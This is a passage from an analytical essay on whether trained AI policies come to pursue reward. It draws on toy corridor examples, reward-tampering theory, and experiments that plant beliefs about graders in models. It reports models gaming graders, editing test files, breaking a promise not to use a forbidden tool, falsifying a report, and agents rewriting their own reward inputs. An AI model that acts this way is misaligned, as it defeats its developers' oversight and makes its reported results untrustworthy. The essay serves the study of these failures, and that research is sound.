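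Robson also argues that utilities take less storage. With 100 possible meals there are 4,950 pairs, so an automaton would have to store 4,950 choices, while a chooser would need only 100 utilities and the ability to compare them. Vromen replies that there is no reason to assume an automaton would store a choice for each pair, and that comparing utilities takes effort every time. This seems right. An animal could settle all 4,950 choices with a short list of priorities, such as meat before fruit and fruit before roots. The storage argument is much stronger when choices involve trading off many considerations, because a short list can't handle those choices well.

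### How far does this apply to reward?

We can apply these models to AI by replacing fitness with reward and asking what training would leave inside a policy. Robson's argument suggests that training may favour an internal scale if the policy keeps meeting new options whose relation to reward is stable. For example, a model that learns to program may never see the same problem twice, but passing the tests always earns reward, so the model would benefit from estimating whether a program will pass. That is an estimate of the rewarded outcome, and a model that cared about passing tests would be more like a person who likes food than one who calculates their expected number of descendants.

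The problem of small samples applies less well to trained policies, because a training process can score millions of episodes, while an organism has few offspring. But the policy often receives no reward as an input, so it may have even less direct evidence about reward than an animal has about its offspring.

Early humans had no way to learn about genes, but a language model can learn from its training data how developers train and grade models. In Samuelson and Swinkels's terms, better information moves the best y towards 0. Sorg and colleagues' results also suggest that intermediate rewards help less as an agent becomes more capable. Human concern for intermediate goods is therefore weaker evidence about a very well-informed AI.

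Better information doesn't necessarily remove existing tastes, because a small taste does little harm. In the numerical example, an individual that knows both probabilities but keeps a taste of y = 0.1 succeeds 55.1% of the time instead of 55.6%. With y = 0.01, the loss is a hundred times smaller. Selection against a taste therefore becomes very weak as the taste approaches zero.

Alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope have argued that training a network is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution changes genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and reward system. The brain then learns during a single lifetime, and most of what it learns is lost at death. Gradient training changes a network's weights directly, and the training reward is more like the brain's own reward signals than like fitness. If they are right, people's indifference to fitness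 is weak evidence about whether a trained model would care about reward, because no brain has ever learned from a fitness signal. The experiments by Singh and colleagues have the same two levels. An outer search, which people do in most AI development, looks for a reward function, and an agent learns from it.

This is a serious objection to using humans and fitness as a direct precedent. One reply is that comparing training with lifetime learning leads to a rather similar conclusion, since people mostly want friends, food and success at work, and seldom the brain's reward signals as such. Another is that some AI training does have both levels. Wang and colleagues' networks could still learn from rewards in new bandit problems after training had ended. In their case, training is more like evolution, and each new bandit problem is more like a lifetime.

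Gradient training can also store far more detailed information in a network than selection can store in a genome. Training could therefore correct a mistaken belief directly, whereas evolution could only compensate for it with a taste, so there is one less reason to expect intermediate tastes in a trained network. But this extra capacity also makes the automaton more realistic, because a large network can hold a much longer list of what to do in different circumstances.

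## Does a wide enough range of situations leave reward as the only possible aim?

Oystercatchers' preference for large eggs could persist because their ancestors never encountered giant model eggs. If such models had been common on beaches for a million years, selection would have worked against that preference. According to the elimination argument, the same reasoning applies to trained policies. Whenever a proxy and reward diverge, a policy that follows the proxy gets less reward than it could, and training pushes it to change. With enough variety in situations, every proxy will eventually fail in this way, leaving reward as the only possible aim.

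### Which situations separate which aims?

Suppose cell 5 of the corridor contains a coin, and an overseer presses a button when she is satisfied with what the agent has done. The button sends the reward signal and ends the episode. An agent that walks to cell 5 may be aiming to move right, to reach the coin, to please the overseer or to raise the reward signal. For any two of these aims, there is some situation in which they would lead the agent to act differently.

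| Aims | A situation in which they favour different actions |
|---|---|
| Move right, or reach the coin | The coin is in cell 1 |
| Move right, or please the overseer | The overseer asks the agent to stay where it is |
| Move right, or raise the signal | The overseer presses the button only if the agent reaches cell 1 |
| Reach the coin, or please the overseer | The overseer asks the agent to leave the coin for someone else |
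| Reach the coin, or raise the signal | A bottle cap lies nearer than the coin, and the overseer can't tell them apart |
| Please the overseer, or raise the signal | A loose wire lets the agent send the signal without the overseer |

Three of these situations are enough to rule out every aim except raising the signal. Moving the coin to cell 1 penalises an agent that always moves right, the bottle cap penalises one that insists on the coin, and the loose wire penalises one that waits for the overseer's approval.

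The penalty also has to be large enough to affect training. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, and the coin is in cell 1 in one episode out of a hundred. An agent that always moves right earns 0.9 in each of the other 99 episodes and nothing in that one. It gets 99% of the possible return, so training would have to gain the last 1% of return to eliminate this behavior.

Separating the overseer's approval from the signal is harder than it looks. An unreliable button isn't enough. Suppose she presses it with probability a when she is satisfied and b when she isn't. If an action satisfies her with probability s, the chance of a signal is

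b + (a − b)s.

If a is greater than b and the agent can't affect either, the action most likely to satisfy her is also the one most likely to produce the signal. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, for example, an action that satisfies her 80% of the time produces the signal 74% of the time, and one that satisfies her half the time produces it half the time. The two aims favour different actions only if the agent can affect the signal other than by satisfying her. The same is true of any rewarded outcome. The bottle cap separates the coin from the signal because the agent can use it to get the signal without the coin. If training never gives the agent such an opportunity, other variety in training won't show whether it is pursuing the outcome or the signal.

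### Optimal policies that can affect their reward signal

If the agent can tamper with its reward signal, an optimal policy does so whenever that increases return, because return counts every signal, whatever caused it. When the loose wire is behind the wall in cell 1, walking from there to cell 5 has a regret of 0.271. But a card with arrows pointing left, left, right and right is optimal, and nothing on it represents the wire or the signal.

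In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied agents that explicitly aim at reward. These idealised agents consider every computable environment consistent with their experience, which no real computer could do. Each may have access to a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets it rewrite its own inputs, including its reward. The reward-maximising agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

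It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because the agent can't earn more than 1 per step even if there is no box. It will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r̄).

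An agent that would otherwise earn 0.5 per step needs to be at most 67% sure, and one that would earn 0.9 needs to be at most 91% sure.

Two other kinds of agent also use the box. One has a goal that depends only on what it observes, so it can feed itself observations that satisfy the goal. The other tries to predict its inputs, so it uses the box to make them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. So the incentive to use the box comes from having an aim that concerns one's own inputs, whether or not that aim is reward. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an instrumental goal to interfere with its reward process. The planner that scores plans by arrival in cell 5 has no such goal.

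Ring and Orseau built the pursuit of reward into their agent, so their result doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from an agent that must learn its goal, using reward as evidence. It can hypothesize that its goal is the satisfactory state of the world that leads people to send a large reward, or that its goal is the sending of the reward itself.

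This agent does the elimination itself. Both hypotheses fit its ordinary experience equally well, so this experience doesn't change its confidence in either. If it triggers the signal when the world is not in the satisfactory state and still receives a reward, it can reject the first hypothesis. No result could count against the second, because any reward the agent receives must have been sent.

The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the second hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the agent gives that hypothesis a 1% probability, and would gain 100 units of reward over its lifetime by acting on it if it were true. The agent should then be willing to give up to one unit of reward to find out.

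The argument assumes that the agent is good enough at forming hypotheses to think of the second one, and that it doesn't start with a strong bias against it. The agent must also understand the benefits of experimenting, lose little by running the experiment, and be able to gain control of the signal despite any attempt to stop it. Most importantly, it must treat reward as evidence about its goal, which neither the card with four arrows nor a planner with a fixed goal does.

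### Do the decisive situations arise in training?

Turner's 2022 essay contains a reply to the elimination argument. Training changes a policy only in response to what the policy does. If the agent never touches the loose wire, the reward for touching it can't make the agent more likely to do so. Proofs that a learning algorithm will find an optimal policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent doing this would soon destroy itself.

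He also argues that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching something red in the mazes with red doors. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that exploration determines which motives the reward function ever evaluates.

An agent that understands its training might deliberately avoid the decisive situations. Many people refuse to try cocaine because they expect they would come to want it. Similarly, an agent that cares about collecting rubbish might leave its reward button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press it again and neglect the rubbish.

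This seems to conflict with the example of the agent on the grid, which protected its aim by going where training rewarded it for going. Commenters on Turner's essay noticed the conflict and suggested that the answer depends on how training works. If training keeps or discards whole policies, an agent preserves its aim by scoring as highly as possible. If training strengthens whatever tendency just led to reward, the agent may preserve its aim better by turning down rewards for things it doesn't care about. Real training may have some of both effects.

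*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides some evidence on exploration, using games where a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes better. When the models' original training data included a switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs in one set-up, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the optimal policy. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' preference for the key and did more harm than good.

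So far this supports Turner. But in one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, and its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. Most likely, learning to switch on other rules carried over to this one. A policy might likewise learn to exploit graders where it can during training, and then exploit them in a situation that training never included.

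In a later post, Turner distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program that doesn't work. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the numerical signal for its own sake. In the corridor, going to the bottle cap is specification gaming, and an agent that used the wire because it wanted the signal would be optimising reward. Turner argues that the reward hacking seen in language models is almost entirely specification gaming, which his earlier essay did not rule out. He adds that a model in an Anthropic experiment almost never altered its own reward function when it had the chance.

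Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, which assumed that a policy would come to care about other things before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

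### Is seeking reward simply the better strategy?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to select the first strategy. The task and the reward differ even in ordinary cases unless developers take extraordinary care, so the agent doesn't have to stumble on anything as unusual as a loose wire. For example, if a grader wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, an agent that predicts the grader's verdicts can gain a little reward that an agent concerned only with good answers will miss.

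Turner answered that a higher score is a reason to expect training to find a strategy, but not an account of how training gets there. The one-parameter policy used earlier to illustrate REINFORCE shows why this matters. Let p now be the probability that the policy reasons about its grader in a given episode, and let g be the extra reward that this reasoning earns on average. The expected return then rises with the parameter θ at the rate

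p(1 − p)g.

The rate is 0.25g when p is 0.5, but about 0.001g, or 250 times smaller, when p is 0.001. A strategy that always gets more reward may therefore hardly spread if the policy seldom tries it. This makes Turner's concession about language models important, because a model that already reasons fairly often about graders starts from a much higher p.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward function both affect how it changes during reinforcement learning. Its developers predicted these changes more accurately when they combined the two. A related equation predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

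Even if Christiano is right, ordinary grading errors eliminate only some of the aims in the table. They penalise an agent that cares about the task, but not one that wants the overseer's approval, since her mistakes bring approval as well as reward. Only something like the wire would separate the two. The difference may not matter for many safety purposes, because an agent that wants either approval or reward would exploit her mistakes, and OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both aims.

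An agent could also gain reward from grading errors without thinking about graders. It might have one habit of writing longer answers to essay questions and another of adding unnecessary checks to its code, each of which happens to get a higher score from the relevant grader.

### Why might varied training favour reward-seeking?

A collection of such habits may become harder to learn as training becomes more varied. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait, such as a pattern of reasoning, more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

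Biologists do similar accounting with the Price equation, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. For one update, it can be written as

change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs].

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and Δs is the change in s for that same answer. The first term, selection, is positive when answers that show the trait more strongly become more likely. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader, and an update makes each of them 20% more likely. Selection then raises the proportion to 12%. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait within the same answer, for example because the network's internal activity while producing it differs after the update.

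In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems but kept three of its internal features from changing for any given answer, so only selection among answers could change the features' averages. The direction of each change depended on whether the feature was initially associated with high or low reward. The selection term contains the covariance between a trait and reward, so a trait can spread without causing the reward. For example, reasoning about the grader could spread merely because it tends to appear in careful answers that would have scored well without it.

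To see why variety would matter, suppose a developer can run 10,000 episodes and divides them equally among some number of environments. A habit that works in only one environment earns a reward of n/(n + 100) after n episodes of practice there. A general strategy is harder to learn, but practice in any environment improves it everywhere, so it earns n/(n + 1,000) after n episodes across all environments.

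| Environments | Episodes in each | Reward from separate habits | Reward from the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The general strategy does better when there are more than ten environments. With unlimited episodes, both strategies would approach 1 for any number of environments, so it matters that the prediction assumes a fixed amount of computing.

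*Physics of RL* presents a more detailed toy model, in which reward-seeking and local habits compete. In each episode the model either reasons about reward or doesn't, and it practises whichever approach it uses. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. Reasoning and skill can each transfer between environments, especially similar ones. In simulations, more environments favoured reward-seeking, provided that it started with an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the habits. Variety could also make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking, and the number of environments required roughly followed a power law. Under such a law, if a tenfold lower probability required four times as many environments, a hundredfold lower one would require sixteen times as many.

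The essay acknowledges that many of its assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that getting better at a task through local habits does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach to it. A model with enough capacity and training could also memorise good actions for every training environment.

Strategies other than reward-seeking also work across environments. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is widely useful but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Trying to do what the instructions ask is also useful almost everywhere, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over following instructions. Reward-seeking has an advantage only if the environments contain grading errors that an agent can exploit better by thinking about the grader. Adding many new environments with accurate graders might favour general strategies without favouring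 reward-seeking.

Evidence from real training is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI measured an increase in reward-seeking over one training run, but vigji could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

### What would perfect elimination establish?

Suppose training includes every situation in the table, in every combination, and produces a policy that is optimal in all of them. This fixes what the policy does in those situations, except where more than one action is optimal. If the policy pursues its aim competently, this also rules out each of moving right, reaching the coin and pleasing the overseer as its sole aim.

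A wide range of situations would still leave several possible aims besides reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the same argument supports rival predictions about what AI systems will want, because an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some motives similar to reward-seeking. An AI might want each of its actions to receive strong reinforcement, or it might want developers to deploy it and care about reward only as a means to that.

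Ring and Orseau argued that, in one simplified case, an optimal reward-maximiser would behave identically to an optimal agent whose only aim was to keep its program intact. There, the environment can rewrite the agent's program, and an agent that loses its program becomes one that always sets its own reward to 0. The two agents behave the same way because keeping the program intact guarantees maximum reward, while losing it forfeits the reward.

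More variety in training may not distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants reward only to avoid being modified, because training uses reward to change the policy. Developers could try to convince the agent that a training episode was not part of training, but that would work only if the agent believed them.

Even if the situations ruled out every aim except reward, the policy might have no aims at all. It could be an indexed stack of cards with an action for every combination of coin, bottle cap, instructions and wire. If someone then installed a second wire in cell 3, a well-informed agent that wanted the signal would use it, while an agent following the cards would walk past it.

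## Can experiments tell whether a trained model is pursuing reward?

One language model might write good programs because its developers want them, and another because it expects its grader to reward them. Where the grader rewards what the developers want, both models write the same programs and earn the same reward, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by their programs or scores. The experimenter has to find a situation where the two aims lead to different behaviour, and make sure the model understands that situation.

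### Moving the coin

The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier comes from the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for collecting the coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

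How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing the coin, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59% of the time and a baseline agent got it 56% of the time, a difference that may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent would run straight past a coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it. Their agents hit it more often than that, even when they had only seen the coin at the right-hand end in training, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

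Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make an agent seek out coins anywhere. The elimination argument predicts this result for these two aims.

The experiment can't separate the coin from the reward signal, because the coin produces the signal wherever it is. It also can't establish what the agents that ran past the coin were pursuing, because an agent that wanted reward but wrongly believed that the wall at the end produced it would also have run past the coin. To exclude this explanation, an experimenter would have to correct the agent's belief and see whether its behaviour changed. There is no obvious way to do that with a small game-playing network, but language models acquire beliefs from text.

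### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If a model works hard to pass certain tests because it thinks they determine its reward, it should redirect its efforts when it learns that they no longer do.

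The simplest way to change a model's belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. When the researchers tried this, some models recognised the test. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it may have been seeking reward by appearing not to. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Some of the beliefs are also implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops, so a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt.

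Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on invented documents written as if some claim were true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each claim, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one invented transcript of a staff meeting, a speaker says that double quotation marks in code reflect OpenAI's core values. The documents describe what various authorities prefer, not how AI models behave, because a model might simply copy behaviour it had read about.

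Most of the invented preferences concerned Python coding style. A programmer can build a list with a multi-line loop or a one-line "comprehension", use single or double quotation marks, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at once. Neither option is generally right in any of these cases, so there is little reason for a model to favor one by default.

### Why set two authorities against each other?

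Højmark and colleagues first planted a belief about one authority at a time, which gave misleading results. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims only to please users might learn that the grader rewards comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

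The remedy was to plant two opposing beliefs at once and make two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Let R be the proportion of programs that contain comprehensions. The measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

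The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader and −100 for one that always follows users. It is zero for a model that ignores both or fails to recall the documents while it works.

Højmark and colleagues convert each proportion R to its log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], before averaging over several features and tasks. This keeps an effect from being hidden when a habit is already very common or very rare. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, about the same as a rise from 50% to 92%.

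Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the authority that the version was trained to please in every comparison. For example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader, and training did move the gap towards users. These checks show that the method can detect a preference that researchers deliberately instilled with a small amount of training, but a preference that arises from long reinforcement learning might behave differently.

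### Results from one training run

The main results come from four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. This training aimed only at capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

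On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, such as users and EU law, the gap changed much less. This comparison matters because later checkpoints might simply be better at absorbing documents, which should have increased their response to all the authorities. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but weaker or uncertain on some others, including a set of longer programming exercises.

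Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of style. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, but it gets access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
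|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, which tempted the models to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader runs tests, that the tests would fail if it stopped using the tool, and that it should therefore promise not to use the tool and use it anyway.

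The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of these documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion did not make it much less honest than usual. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, even though in the same documents the leadership wanted the task completed. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than usual under both beliefs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading documents about promises makes any model somewhat more inclined to keep its own.

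### Is cheating the same as seeking reward?

A model that cheats may have learned only a habit, such as skipping difficult tests. To find out whether learning to cheat has wider effects, Højmark and colleagues examined two models that had learned to alter test files when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks.

When choosing between loops and comprehensions in short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 2 points before the training and 15 after. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploit that the models had learned, and choosing a comprehension has nothing to do with editing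 a test file, so a narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the results.

### What does a larger gap show?

A model with a large gap must carry information about what the grader rewards and use it to choose its actions, because reversing its beliefs about what is rewarded reverses its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a high score or an exploited test, and it shows more than a probe can.

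The gap is less informative about why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both models that want reward for its own sake and those that want it as a means to something else. They also acknowledge that some authority they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

The method has several limitations. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before it worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model might mean only that the method needed more adjustment. The fine-tuning could have changed more than the intended beliefs. If the documents about one authority were more persuasive, the gap would favour that authority, though this wouldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. Most of the tasks were short, and beliefs that a model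 could state correctly when asked didn't always come up during more complex work.

Run-to-run noise seems to be a smaller problem. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model five times in one setting, and the proportion of comprehensions at the end of training ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably greater.

Most importantly, the rising trend comes from a single training run, and vigji looked for the same effect in Olmo 3 without finding it. These models are also not optimal. The results concern what one kind of training produced before reaching an optimum, and a policy that earns the highest possible reward might have developed differently.

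### Representations of graders in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes early versions of the model with a similar tendency. They reasoned about graders when nothing in the task mentioned one. When asked to schedule a social media post for a business, one version listed what "the grader" would probably check, such as whether the post contained a discount code and no hashtags. Anthropic did not see clear cases of this in the final model's written reasoning.

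A model can reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. To look for such reasoning in the model's internal activity, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model translates a pattern of activity into a short description and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Anthropic applied it at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In around 5% of episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading, Anthropic judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. The descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic doesn't regard these rates as precise.

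Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), two releases of one model with different safeguards, divides programming environments by how easily a model could exploit the AI models that grade it. Awareness of graders was more common in the exploitable environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Both increased over training.

Anthropic also intervened on the model's internal activity. It compared the activity after the words "The Assistant is writing code:" with the activity after longer versions that mentioned training, grading or exploiting a judge. It then subtracted the resulting directions from the model's activity while the model worked in exploitable environments. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. The part of its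 reward that depended on such behaviour also fell. Anthropic kept the change small enough that output quality hardly fell, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain these results.

This is good evidence that the representation affects the model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the model works out what its grader wants and then supplies it. One of the directions came from a prompt about a style that exploits the judge, so subtracting it might have suppressed that style directly. The model might also have learned to add such remarks whenever a task looks like training, in which case the representation would trigger a habit. In another experiment, Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use. The remarks became less common and reward fell, but awareness of graders decreased only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter too.

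Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one it released. The changes mostly concerned how the model presented its work, and suppressing the representation did not cause any serious misbehaviour. Anthropic did not try strengthening the representation to see whether the model would cheat more, which it describes as the direct test.

A forum post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, describes experiments that steer a model towards and away from a representation of automated grading. Steering away from it made the model more likely to play a game fairly. When a task included grading instructions, it also made the model willing to give a better answer that would score lower. This is close to the comparison needed because it separates an answer's quality from its reward. Steering towards the representation made the model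 think more about cheating at the game, but not cheat more. Strong steering away from the representation often made the model reinterpret what the game was about, so those results are hard to interpret.

Anthropic found related signs in later models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a case from internal use in which a near-final version of the model fetched a web page with a tool that its instructions had ruled out. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see this, although the episode was not part of training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that written reasoning about graders during training was about as common in those models as in Opus 5 on matched programming tasks, and more common on programming tasks than in environments that concern alignment.

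### Does it matter how training presents the rewarded behaviour?

These experiments all examine a model after some training. Another approach is to reward the same behaviour under different instructions and compare the resulting models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding models for cheating on programming tasks also made them behave worse in situations unlike those in training. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but misbehaved less elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a smaller gap between what developers intend and what the grader rewards. Unlike a model that cheats without permission, one that cheats with permission does not practise going against its developers' wishes.

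Both kinds of model earned reward for similar actions, so the actions and the reward can't by themselves determine what a model learns to care about. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, since actions that look the same may come from different computations.

The experiment does not directly test whether either model pursues reward. Much of the misbehaviour occurred where it would earn no reward, so a general disregard for what developers want would explain it at least as well as a desire for high scores. Applying the contrastive method to both models would show whether permission to cheat also makes a model less sensitive to its grader.

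Inoculation may also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might then behave well in most tests but badly when a prompt resembles those it saw in training.

### Which aims remain to be separated?

A model that reliably follows its grader when the grader and the developers disagree might want the grader's approval, a high score, or protection from modification. The table shows how a model with each of these aims would differ from one that cares about what its developers want, assuming each model has no other aims and believes what it learns about its situation.

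| What the model wants | Grader and developers disagree | They disagree, and the score can't affect training or release | There is no grader, but the model can write its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do what its developers want | Follows the developers | Follows the developers | Leaves the score alone |
| The grader's approval | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Has no reason to change the score |
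| A high score | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Gives itself a high score |
| To avoid modification | Follows the grader | Has no reason to follow the grader | Changes the score only if training would use it |

Højmark and colleagues tested only the situation in the first column. In principle, researchers could use synthetic documents to give a model the beliefs needed for the other two. The last column plays the same role as the loose wire in the corridor.

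Those beliefs would be hard to make convincing, especially to a model that wants to avoid modification, because it has a strong reason to doubt any claim that its score no longer matters. A model that doesn't change its own score may not care about it, or may expect someone to notice the change. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models will detect planted beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have acted on them.
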